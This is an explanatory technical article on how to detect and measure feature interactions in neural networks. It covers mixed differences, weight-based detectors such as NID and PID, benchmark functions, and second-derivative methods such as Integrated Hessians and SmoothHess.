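# Detecting and quantifying feature interactions in trained neural networks

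## What a feature interaction is and what must be decided before measuring one

A feature interaction is a joint effect of two or more model inputs that differs from the sum of their separate effects. In a model that scores film reviews, the word "not" may lower the score slightly and the word "bad" may lower it a lot, while "not bad" raises it, so the effect of the phrase is not the sum of the effects of its words. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, trace the study of interactions to the field trials that John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert ran at the Rothamsted Experimental Station in the nineteenth century. Those trials used factorial designs, in which the experimenter observes every combination of the treatments. Ronald Fisher later insisted that only such designs give information about interactions, and his analysis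 of variance provided a test for interactions between pairs.

In a linear regression, the analyst specifies an interaction as a product term, w₃x₁x₂, and reads its strength from the coefficient w₃. A neural network has anywhere from a few hundred to many billions of fitted weights, but no such coefficient. According to *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017), interactions in a simple layered network arise at the hidden units, and later layers carry them to the output. Hidden units are intermediate nodes that pass a weighted sum of their inputs through a nonlinear function. Because the analyst doesn't specify these interactions, they have to be measured.

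### Additivity and how it fails

Under the usual definition, given in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008), two variables x₁ and x₂ interact if the function cannot be written as a sum of two functions, one that ignores x₁ and one that ignores x₂. Variables can interact without being multiplied together. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) gives the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is 2 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when either or both are −1. No function of x₁ plus a function of x₂ can produce those four values.

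Getting a number out of this requires the network's output with some of the input taken away. Call an input feature any unit of the input that the measurer can keep or remove, and write v(S) for the masked output, the single number that the network returns when only the features in the set S remain. Suppose a sentiment model receives the words "not", "bad" and "film", numbered 1, 2 and 3, and gives these (invented) outputs, where positive means favourable:

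| Words kept | Masked output |
|---|---|
| none | v(∅) = 0 |
| not | v(1) = −1 |
| bad | v(2) = −3 |
| film | v(3) = 0 |
| not, bad | v(12) = 2 |
| not, film | v(13) = −1 |
| bad, film | v(23) = −3 |
| not, bad, film | v(123) = 3 |

Alone, "not" moves the output by −1 and "bad" moves it by −3. If effects added up, the two together would give −4. They give 2, so there are 6 units that neither word accounts for. The general recipe is the mixed difference:

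v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅) = 2 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 6

The joint effect of the pair, v(12) − v(∅), is 2, and its interaction is 6. Explanation methods report both quantities for groups of features, so it helps to check which one a plot shows.

If we put "film" back into all four terms, the mixed difference becomes v(123) − v(13) − v(23) + v(3) = 3 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 7. The words and the network are the same, but the answer changes because a pairwise interaction is always measured against a background of other features. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) calls the value with everything else absent (6) the pure interaction and the value with everything else present (7) the full interaction. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) averages the mixed difference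 over randomly drawn backgrounds, which would give 6.5 here if "film" were present half the time. None of these values is wrong, but reporting an interaction of 6 is incomplete without saying which background was used.

The leftover 7 − 6 = 1 is itself an interaction, among all three words. The order of an interaction is the number of features that take part in it: "not" and "bad" form an interaction of order two, the extra 1 has order three, and the effect of a single feature, of order one, goes by the name of main effect. For a group B on a background S, the mixed difference is the alternating sum

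Σ (−1)^(|B|−|C|) v(S ∪ C), over all subsets C of B,

so every feature added to the group doubles the number of outputs that the measurer needs. What comes out is the part of the joint effect on that background that remains after subtracting what all smaller subgroups contribute.

The background can also hide an interaction. With "bad" absent, the mixed difference of "not" and "film" is −1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. With "bad" present, it is 3 − 2 + 3 − 3 = 1. Under the splitting definition, a group can interact only if every smaller group inside it does too, so "not" and "film" do interact. Testing the pair with every other word masked would miss this interaction.

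For features that vary continuously, such as the brightness of a pixel, we can compute the difference from four outputs a small step apart and divide it by the product of the two steps. As the steps shrink, this ratio becomes the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂. Friedman and Popescu's criterion is that two numeric variables interact if the square of this derivative, averaged over inputs, is above zero. The derivative and the difference can disagree badly because the derivative describes the function at a single point, while the difference compares points that may be far apart. For example, the mixed derivative of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is zero everywhere except on the line where the function bends, where it does not exist, but the difference between the corners above is 2.

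### The network, the data and the world

Feature interactions depend on the function being studied, so two models can have different interactions on the same sentence. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) gave "this movie was not bad" to two sentiment models. DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model, classed it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and their method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network that they trained from scratch classed it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, including one between "movie" and "bad". The interactions differed, even though the grammar was the same, because only DistilBERT had learned how "not" changes the meaning of "bad".

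Correlation is also distinct from interaction. Two features correlate when knowing one helps to predict the other, whatever a network does with them. A network can add two nearly identical features, which involves no interaction, or multiply two independent ones, which does. The two concepts can be confused when a measure uses the data distribution. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives an example in which the target equals X₁ + X₂ + cX₁X₂ and the features are normally distributed with variance 1. With c = 0 and independent features, each feature alone explains half of the variance and both together explain all of it. With c = √6 and a correlation of 0.5, the figures are the same, because the interaction adds joint predictive power, the correlation makes the features partly redundant, and these effects cancel. The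 two cases therefore can't be distinguished by measuring how well each subset of features predicts the target.

Correlation between features can also flip the sign of an estimated interaction. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) considers f = x₁x₂ on data where x₁ always equals x₂. Averaging the output over the data given x₁ yields a "main effect" of x₁², and doing the same for x₂ yields x₂². Subtracting both from the product leaves an estimated interaction that equals −x₁x₂ on this data, the opposite of the term in the function.

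Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that are absent from the true relationship that produced the data. When two inputs are strongly correlated, a nonlinear effect of one fits about as well as an interaction between the two. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) tested synthetic functions with known structure. The largest score for any non-interacting pair was zero when Oh analysed the true function itself, but 0.04–0.05 standard deviations of the output for models fitted to noisy samples of those functions. That is small, but it combines errors of the measuring method with interactions that the fitted model really has and the true function does not. A measured interaction is therefore primarily evidence about the network, and any claim about sentiment, medicine or house prices needs a further argument.

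### Why one score per feature is not enough

Most common explanation tools give each feature a single score. The best known, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is the change in output when a feature is added, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added. For the three-word example, this gives "not" 7/3, "bad" 1/3 and "film" 1/3. These scores add up to the full output of 3, as they should, but "bad" gets the same score as "film", a word that has no effect on its own.

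The tie arises because, as Fumagalli and colleagues explain, the Shapley value gives each feature its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. The score for "bad" is therefore −3 + 6/2 + 1/3 = 1/3, and nobody can recover the main effect and the interactions from that score alone. Fumagalli and colleagues saw something similar in a real sentiment model given the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative effect alone and a positive Shapley value, because it takes part in positive interactions with "bad" and with "enjoyable".

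Other attribution methods have the same problem. Janizek and colleagues built a network for the exclusive-or function, whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, gave identical scores when both features were off and when both were on, even though nothing happened in the first case and two positive effects cancelled in the second. Oh found that, in random forests trained on tabular data, 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly equal SHAP values acted in different ways, for instance one by itself and the other only in combination. That percentage may not carry over to neural networks, though the averaging that causes the ties is the same.

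In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) rewrote the trolley problem to have a clear correct answer, which GPT-4o mini gave only 8% of the time. SHAP highlighted individual occurrences of "trolley", but replacing that word with "tram" or "streetcar" barely changed the prediction. Their method found an interaction between two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", and replacing all four brought the failure rate close to zero. This is only one prompt, and replacing four words changes a text more than replacing one. A control that replaced four other words would make the test stronger.

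Single scores are sometimes enough. In one of the settings Ma and colleagues tried with features inside language models, the sum of individual effects left only about 2% of the variance in the output unexplained. But the unexplained share was above zero in all 57 of their settings, and they knew it was small in that one only because they measured it.

Different kinds of interaction can have the same pairwise value. Oh compares an OR function at an input where both features are on with an AND function at an input where only one is. Averaging over random values for the absent features, the mixed difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25 for OR and 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 for AND. In the OR case, either feature alone is enough to make the output 1, whereas in the AND case, the feature that is off stops the other from having an effect. The features' separate effects are needed to distinguish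 the two cases.

### Six decisions before the first model call

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by three choices: how a method removes features, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence. Measuring interactions requires a few more choices.

1. The unit of input. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, used words for film reviews, sentences for questions about several articles, and image patches plus caption words for pictures. The unit settles what can count as an interaction at all. If "not bad" is one unit in the example above, the interaction of 6 vanishes into a main effect of 2, and all that remains is an interaction of 1 with "film".

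2. The output scalar. A network usually returns many numbers and the mixed difference needs one. For classifiers a common choice is the logit, the raw score of a class before conversion into a probability. For generated text, Butler and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how improbable the original answer becomes under the masked prompt. Effects that add up in logits generally stop adding up in probabilities.

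3. The meaning of absence. The measurer can put a fixed baseline value in place of a missing feature, or average over values from the data, with or without regard to the features that remain. For a term βx₁x₂ and a baseline (b₁, b₂), the interaction in Fumagalli and colleagues' framework is β(x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂). It disappears whenever either feature happens to sit at its baseline, however large β is.

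4. One input or a whole distribution. A local measure concerns a single prediction, like the 6 and the 7 above. A global measure summarises behaviour across a dataset, for instance as a share of the variance of the output. Signed interactions can cancel in an average, which is why Oh also reports the mean of their absolute values. A global figure for "not" and "bad" would also lump together reviews that contain "not bad" and reviews where the two words stand ten sentences apart.

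5. The highest order. Among 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five. Whoever stops at pairs must also decide what becomes of the higher orders: leave them out, as the pure interaction does, or let them count towards the pairs, in full or in part.

6. The budget of model calls. With a fixed baseline, one interaction among s features on one background costs 2^s calls. The complete table of masked outputs costs 2^n, which is eight calls for three words and over a million for twenty. Averaging over replacement values multiplies the bill. Methods that assume only a few interactions matter get by with far less: Butler and colleagues put the cost of SPEX, the predecessor of ProxySPEX, at roughly 20,000 calls for 100 features up to order five, and ProxySPEX needs about a tenth of the calls that SPEX does. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of the 65,536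 subsets of 16 features, fitted their model on 256 and tested it on the other 128. They caution that the error on the test subsets contains both the interactions above the fitted order and the ordinary error of fitting from a small sample.

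## Finding interactions in the weights and testing a detector on known cases

A detector that works from the weights makes no model calls, so the call budget doesn't limit it. The best known is Neural Interaction Detection (NID), introduced by Michael Tsang, Dehua Cheng and Yan Liu in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*. It takes a trained feedforward network and returns a single ranked list of feature groups for the whole network, rather than one per input.

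### From weights to a score

NID relies on the fact that features can interact in a feedforward network only if their signals reach a common hidden unit. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units in its last hidden layer. If no hidden unit receives signals from both x₁ and x₂, each unit in that layer depends on at most one of them. The output is then the sum of a function that doesn't depend on x₁ and a function that doesn't depend on x₂, which is the definition of no interaction.

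In a trained network hardly any weight is exactly zero, so every feature meets every other one and this fact alone rules out nothing. NID therefore grades the meetings. For a group of features G at unit i of the first hidden layer, the score is

ω_i(G) = z_i · min |W_ij|, over all features j in G,

where W_ij is the weight from feature j to unit i. The factor z_i stands for the unit's influence on the output. The whole row of these factors is

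z = |w|ᵀ · |W⁽ᴸ⁾| · … · |W⁽²⁾|,

where w holds the output weights and W⁽²⁾ to W⁽ᴸ⁾ are the weight matrices of the later hidden layers. In other words, we multiply the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and add up the paths. With ReLU units, z_i is an upper bound on how fast the output can change when the unit's value changes. The score of a pair is the sum of ω_i over all first-layer units.

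Taking the minimum prevents a group from scoring highly just because one member has a huge weight. Tsang, Cheng and Liu compared six kinds of average, including the minimum, which ranked the most correct interactions ahead of the first false one. They also fitted a quadratic to ReLU(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂) on inputs between −1 and 1. The coefficient of x₁x₂ was between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller absolute weight, regardless of the larger one.

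Here is the calculation on an invented network with three inputs and two hidden units:

y = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.1x₃) − 2·ReLU(0.5x₂ + 1.5x₃)

| Pair | First unit | Second unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 3 |
| x₂, x₃ | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1.3 |
| x₁, x₃ | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 0.3 |

NID uses a greedy search to find groups of any size. For each unit, it ranks the features by absolute weight and takes the top two, the top three and so on as candidate groups. The first unit above gives {x₁, x₂} a score of 3 and {x₁, x₂, x₃} a score of 0.3, while the second gives {x₂, x₃} a score of 1 and the triple a score of 0. With 30 inputs and 140 units, this produces at most 4,060 candidates, compared with more than a billion possible groups. NID then adds the top-ranked groups one by one to an additive model and ends the list when that model predicts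 as well as the full network.

The greedy search is poor at distinguishing interactions of different orders because the groups that one unit proposes are always nested. Tsang, Cheng and Liu report that NID often mistakes x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which contains only pairwise interactions, for a single three-way interaction. When they planted non-nested groups of two to five features, NID recovered only 19–30% of them at each order. So a pairwise ranking from NID is more trustworthy than a finding that an interaction has order four.

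### Main effects that score as interactions

A network also needs hidden units to fit the nonlinear effect of a single feature. To fit x₃², for instance, it uses several units with large weights from x₃, and ordinary training doesn't stop other features from having nonzero weights into the same units. Any feature that has them gets an interaction score with x₃, even if other units cancel the joint effect.

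NID can report an interaction that doesn't exist when the nonlinear parts of hidden units cancel. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) equals x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction, while ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) equals |x₁ + x₂|, which has one. NID gives the pair a score of 2 in both cases because it uses absolute values, which discard the sign. Tsang, Cheng and Liu consider exact cancellation highly unlikely in practice, but partial cancellation is enough to inflate a score.

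To fix this, they give each feature its own small network and add the outputs of these networks to the main network's output. They also apply an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, to the main network only. A main effect then adds less to the penalty if it goes through the small network, and the penalty shrinks unimportant weights in the main one.

Scores that aren't based on weights have this problem too. In *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate what share of a detector's top pairs is false. Their method, Diamond, gives each feature a decoy with the same correlations but no bearing on the target, and uses pairs containing decoys as the control. The estimate failed with existing interaction scores because pairs of real features and pairs with decoys had visibly different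 score distributions. It worked only after they removed the main effects from the scores.

### The ten test functions

For real data nobody has a list of the true interactions, so Tsang, Cheng and Liu planted some. They wrote ten functions, F1 to F10, of ten inputs each, trained networks on data generated from them and checked which pairs NID ranked highest. F8 is typical:

x₁x₂ + 2^(x₃+x₅+x₆) + 2^(x₃+x₄+x₅+x₇) + sin(x₇ sin(x₈+x₉)) + arccos(0.9x₁₀)

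Two features count as a true pair if they share an interacting term, which makes 12 of the 45 pairs in F8 true. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true pair ranks above a randomly chosen false one. It ranges from 0.5 for chance performance to 1 for a perfect ranking. Each function had 30,000 data points, a third of them for training, and the networks had four hidden layers of 140, 100, 60 and 20 units.

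Three years later, *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the products of weights with a measure of connectivity. Its method, Persistence Interaction Detection (PID), divides all weights by the largest one, then lowers a threshold from 1 to 0 and switches on each connection when the threshold passes its weight. A group of features is born at a unit when all its members are connected through that unit to the output, and dies when another feature joins. The group's score is the sum of its squared lifetimes over units.

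In the small network above, {x₁, x₂} is born at the first unit at 1/3 and dies at 0.1/3, when x₃ joins, so its score is 0.3² = 0.09. {x₂, x₃} is born at the second unit at 0.5/3 and dies at 0, so its score is 0.028. PID therefore ranks the two pairs in the same order as NID, but it treats the path to the output differently. NID multiplies the score by the unit's influence, whereas in PID only the weakest connection determines when a group is born.

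The table gives the average AUC over the ten functions and, separately, the AUC on F6. Additive Groves, the strongest older method in the comparison, tests each candidate interaction by fitting tree models with and without it.

| Detector | Average AUC | AUC on F6 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way analysis of variance | 0.721 | 0.780 |
| Additive Groves | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| NID, plain network (2017) | 0.92 | 0.98 |
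| NID, with single-feature networks (2017) | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| NID, networks trained by Liu and colleagues | 0.951 | 0.999 |
| PID, same networks | 0.957 | 1.0 |
| NID, ten times the L1 penalty | 0.876 | 0.740 |
| PID, ten times the L1 penalty | 0.885 | 0.769 |

This was a strong result for NID in 2017, and it was also orders of magnitude faster than Additive Groves. The single-feature networks worked as intended on two functions with main effects, raising the AUC from 0.79 to 0.85 on F2 and from 0.85 to 0.996 on F4, but a drop on F6 cancelled the gain.

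The case for PID over NID is weak. PID leads by 0.006 on average, while changing the penalty shifts both methods' results by about 0.07. Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much small changes to the weights can change a PID score, but with 140 first-layer units the bound is 1,680 times the largest weight change. No score can exceed 140, so the bound is uninformative once a normalised weight has changed by more than about 0.08.

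### What the weights leave out

NID ignores the biases, so its scores don't reflect whether a unit is nonlinear over the input range. If we add a bias of 4 to the first unit of the example and let the inputs range from −1 to 1, the sum inside the ReLU stays between 0.9 and 7.1. The unit is then linear over the whole range, so x₁ and x₂ no longer interact, but their score is still 3.

NID has the opposite problem when features first combine after the first layer, because it misses their interaction. In ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1), each first-layer unit depends on only one feature, so the NID score is 0. But with inputs of 0 or 1, the output is 1 only when both are 1, so the mixed difference is 1. Tsang, Cheng and Liu restricted the search to the first layer for speed and left later layers to future work. PID can target any layer, though its tests on these functions used the first.

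A third type of error comes from terms that share a feature. In *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (2022), a modified NID ranked the pair x₄ and x₆ third, although the two features never appear in the same term. Each interacts with x₅, in the planted terms 0.5x₄x₅ and 0.125x₅²x₆, and units that contribute to both terms will combine all three features.

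Adapting the method to other architectures takes more than a change of formula. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and Liu and colleagues argue that a global list of interacting pixels is meaningless there because objects appear in different places in different images. They rewrite the convolution as one large matrix and scale its weights by the activations for a particular image. They use this to produce heat maps for small pictures of digits and clothes, and call these results exploratory. In a transformer, attention recomputes the strength of the connection between two words for each input, so there is no fixed weight between them to take a minimum over.

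### When the miss is the network's

F6 contains the term √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), which plants three pairwise interactions. When at least one of the three inputs is close to −1 or 1, this term is roughly a constant plus three main effects, ½x₈² + ½x₉² + ½x₁₀². Tsang, Cheng and Liu plotted what their single-feature networks had learned for these inputs and found parabolas. The network had learned main effects instead of the planted interactions, so NID gave the pairs weak scores and was penalized for this in the benchmark.

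Liu and colleagues think the same happened in their plain networks under the stronger penalty, where each relevant first-layer unit had a large weight from only one of the three features. This evidence is weaker, because a network with the same pattern of first-layer weights could square the features separately in the first layer and take the root of their sum later. Mixed differences of the trained network's output would show whether the features interact.

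The list of true pairs also has problems. In *Beyond Interaction Scores*, Gao and Sun (2026) computed the strength of all 104 true pairs in the ten functions. Forty were below 2% of the function's standard deviation, nearly all of these because a higher-order term had been split into pairs. Two pairs had no interaction at all, which can happen because of the input range. For example, F7 contains max(x₃x₄ + x₆, 0). With inputs between −1 and 1, as in nine of the ten functions in 2017, the maximum makes x₃ and x₆ interact. Chen and colleagues drew the inputs from 0 to 1, where x₃x₄ + x₆ is never negative, so the maximum has no effect and x₆ is simply added.

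Researchers still use these functions. *SCAN* (2026) takes F2, F8 and F9 and adds 40 irrelevant inputs. Gao and Sun ran several detectors on F1 to F10 and two further functions, and measured the share of true pairs among the top 15. On the same fitted networks, the share was 67% for NID, 94% for Integrated Hessians (a score built from second derivatives), and 95% for their own method, LENS. NID is no longer the strongest detector, but the size of the gap may differ on other networks because weight-based scores depend heavily on the training penalty.

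LENS uses only a model's predictions. It tabulates the average output over a grid of values for two features, subtracts the row and column means to remove main effects, and checks whether a second network trained on separate data shows the same leftover pattern. With inputs from 0 to 1 and 20 irrelevant features, it reported no false pairs on F1 to F10 and found every pair above the 2% mark when the models were networks. Diamond found 45–47% of those pairs. The comparison somewhat favors LENS, whose own cutoff is also 2%, but with the mark at 1% it still found about twice as many as Diamond. LENS can miss interactions because it averages over the other features. For example, if x₁₀ is zero on average, the term x₈x₉x₁₀ has no effect on the table for x₈ and x₉.

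One way to separate the detector's errors from the network's is to run the detector directly on the formula that generated the data. *SAILS* (2026) does this, as Oh did before testing fitted models. On the true formulas, Oh's scores correlated at 0.991 with the exact interactions and always had the right sign, so most of the errors on fitted models must come from what those models learned.

This test doesn't work for NID and PID, because they need weights and a formula has none. The nearest equivalent is to compute mixed differences between the planted features in the trained network itself, and to check the detectors' results against those differences instead of the formula.

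## Measuring pairwise interactions with second derivatives

Two networks can compute the same function with different first layers, and NID may give them different scores. Second derivatives avoid this because they depend only on the function, and they apply to architectures that NID can't handle. The simplest measure is the input Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ at one input. If an off-diagonal entry isn't zero, the corresponding two features interact near that input.

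We learn much less from an entry of zero. A ReLU network computes a separate linear function in each region of the input space, so its second derivatives are zero everywhere except on the boundaries between regions, as with ReLU(x₁ + x₂) in the first section. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) points out that averaging the Hessian over nearby points doesn't help, because the average of zeros is zero.

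Smooth networks have a similar problem where their output is saturated, meaning that small changes to the input no longer affect it. Janizek and colleagues note that the exclusive-or network from the first section has a Hessian of zero at all four of its inputs, even though its two features interact. The network is flat around each input and its output changes only between them, so a derivative at any one of them doesn't detect the interaction.

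### Applying Integrated Gradients to itself

Integrated Gradients gets around saturation for single features because its path also crosses the places where the output changes. With a straight path from the baseline x′ to the input x, the score is

φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. Since φᵢ is a function of the input, we can apply Integrated Gradients to it too. Janizek and colleagues call the result Integrated Hessians and write it as Γᵢⱼ = φⱼ(φᵢ), the part of feature i's score due to feature j.

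For two different features, differentiating φᵢ with respect to xⱼ brings out a factor t:

∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ t · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The second application evaluates this derivative at points x′ + s(x − x′), where the leading factor shrinks to s(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Multiplying by xⱼ − x′ⱼ and integrating over s gives

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + st(x − x′)) ds dt

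The diagonal entries have an extra term. Because xᵢ also appears in front of the integral in φᵢ, the product rule adds a first derivative:

Γᵢᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ds dt + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st · ∂²f/∂xᵢ² ds dt

with both derivatives at x′ + st(x − x′). Each row of the matrix sums to the feature's Integrated Gradients score, and the whole matrix sums to f(x) − f(x′).

For the exclusive-or network with both features on, the matrix has 5.48 in both diagonal cells and −5.48 in both off-diagonal cells. Each row sums to zero, which is why Integrated Gradients by itself gave both features zero attribution for this input.

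In practice, a sum over points on the line replaces the double integral. Janizek and colleagues needed fewer than 300 points, and often about 50. If the matrix entries don't add up to f(x) − f(x′), there are too few points.

### Why half of a product lands on the diagonal

For f = x₁x₂ with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of x₁x₂/2. Applying it again splits each of these scores in half, so all four cells of the matrix contain x₁x₂/4.

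For the product x₁x₂ with a baseline of zero, neither feature has any effect alone, because the output stays at zero until both have moved. The mixed difference is therefore x₁x₂. Integrated Hessians puts half of it on the diagonal, whose entries Janizek and colleagues interpret as each feature's main effect after subtracting its interactions with the others.

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) applies the Shapley value, which doesn't use gradients, to itself and also finds a quarter of a two-feature interaction in each cell, so gradients don't cause this result. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) treats Integrated Hessians as one case of a general method that applies one attribution operator to the result of another. It extends the method to three features by applying a third operator.

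In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) object to the split. They call a function a pure interaction of a group if it depends on every feature in the group and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline. They argue that a pairwise method should assign a pure interaction of two features only to that pair. They prove that only one complete decomposition into groups of every size meets this requirement and a few standard ones. Its terms, called synergy functions, are the mixed differences with all other features at the baseline.

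They also work out how Integrated Hessians divides any product of powers. For x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ, the pair gets a share of 2ab/(a + b)², and the two diagonal cells get a²/(a + b)² and b²/(a + b)². The pair's share shrinks as the powers become more unequal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ to show an advantage of Integrated Gradients over the Shapley value. For this function, Integrated Hessians assigns 98% of a pure interaction to the "main effect" of x₁ and only 2% to the pair.

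Their augmented version of the method assigns each single-feature and pairwise synergy directly to its own group, and uses Integrated Hessians only to divide up what remains, which involves three or more features. This fixes the x₁x₂ case, but it requires masked outputs for every feature and every pair, or 5,051 model calls for 100 features.

Janizek and colleagues also describe Γᵢⱼ as explaining the importance of feature i by the value of feature j, and the original split makes sense under that reading. The score of x₁ in the product is x₁x₂/2, which depends equally on both values, so dividing it equally is reasonable. Calling the diagonal a main effect is harder to defend. If a feature has no interactions, its diagonal entry equals its whole attribution, but a nonzero entry doesn't show that the feature has any effect alone. The main effect can be computed from two model calls, one at the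 baseline and one with only that feature changed.

The off-diagonal entries can also be misleading, because positive and negative curvature can cancel along the line. An invented example is f = 9x₁²x₂ − 8x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zero. The mixed difference is 1, but the first term contributes 4 to the pair's share and the second contributes −4, so the Integrated Hessians interaction is zero.

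Published values also follow two conventions. Janizek and colleagues report a single off-diagonal cell, while Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add the two equal cells, which doubles the number.

### Smoothing the ReLU

Integrating along a line doesn't by itself help with ReLU networks, since the second derivative is zero at almost every point of the line. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth curve that approximates it:

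SoftPlus(z) = log(1 + exp(βz)) / β

(Their paper prints the exponent with a minus sign, which would approximate ReLU(−z) instead.) The network does not need retraining. A larger β brings the curve closer to ReLU and concentrates its curvature in a narrower, taller peak at zero.

The choice of β can change the result considerably. The example is an invented network with one unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), evaluated at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zero. The last two columns give one off-diagonal entry.

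| Activation | Mixed difference | Input Hessian | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftPlus, β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.197 | 0.059 |
| SoftPlus, β = 10 | 0.86 | 0.0005 | 0.169 |
| ReLU (limit of large β) | 1 | 0 | 0.173 |

The input Hessian vanishes as β grows because the bend is too far from the input. Integrated Hessians settles at 0.173 because the line crosses the bend and the area under the peak stays the same. But with β = 1, we are measuring a different function, whose mixed difference is only 0.24. We can't detect this change with the completeness check because f(x) − f(x′) equals 1 in all three rows.

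Keeping β small can still reduce the number of points needed. For a network with one layer, Janizek and colleagues derive a bound on the number needed for a given accuracy, and it grows with β². They also found that a smaller β needed fewer points in randomly initialised networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers. A sensible procedure is to raise β until the scores stop changing, adding points as necessary, and to compare the smoothed network's mixed differences with the original's for a few feature pairs.

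Torop and colleagues criticise SoftPlus for smoothing every internal unit separately, which gives only coarse control over which inputs contribute to the result. Their alternative, SmoothHess, smooths the network's output instead. It averages f(x + δ) over zero-mean Gaussian noise δ and takes the Hessian of that average with respect to x.

To compute this Hessian they use Stein's lemma, an identity that turns the average derivative of a function under Gaussian noise into an average of the function times the noise. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the entry for features i and j is

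E[δᵢ · ∂f/∂xⱼ(x + δ)] / σ²

We draw random perturbations, compute the gradient at each, multiply it by the perturbation and average the results. If the gradient with respect to xⱼ tends to be larger where the noise has increased xᵢ, the estimated Hessian entry for xᵢ and xⱼ is positive. This works for ReLU networks because their gradient, though constant within each linear region, jumps between regions. Earlier versions of the lemma required a continuous gradient, but Torop and colleagues proved that the formula gives the Hessian of the smoothed function even when the gradient is discontinuous.

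They tested both kinds of smoothing on a ReLU network that had memorised a function whose mixed derivatives in the four quadrants around the origin are 5, 3, 12 and −10. The equally weighted average is 2.5. SmoothHess returned about 2.5 for noise variances from roughly 0.003 to 1, while SoftPlus passed through that value only briefly, at some β between 100 and about 3,000. This supports their point about control, though only on a single toy network. The average also hides the fact that the mixed derivative is −10 in one quadrant and 12 in another.

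SmoothHess values still depend on the standard deviation of the noise. For the single ReLU unit above, the entry at the input (1, 1) is about 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.3 and 0.22 with a standard deviation of 1. The values also describe curvature around the input, so they don't add up to a change in output as those of Integrated Hessians do.

### Tests on planted pairs

To compare Integrated Hessians with other methods, Janizek and colleagues adapted a benchmark called Remove and Retrain. In the original, the tester deletes the features that a method ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much worse it performs. Deleting two features removes their main effects as well as their interaction, so Janizek and colleagues changed the labels instead.

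The researchers drew 10 independent Gaussian features and chose 20 of the 45 possible pairs. The label was a weighted sum of one term per pair, and the trained network's predictions had a correlation of over 0.99 with it. For each method, they then multiplied the term for the top-ranked pair by random noise, retrained the network five times, and continued down the ranking. The error rises faster when a method ranks the interactions better. They repeated the test with five kinds of term: tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ), cos(xᵢ + xⱼ), the product, the maximum and the minimum.

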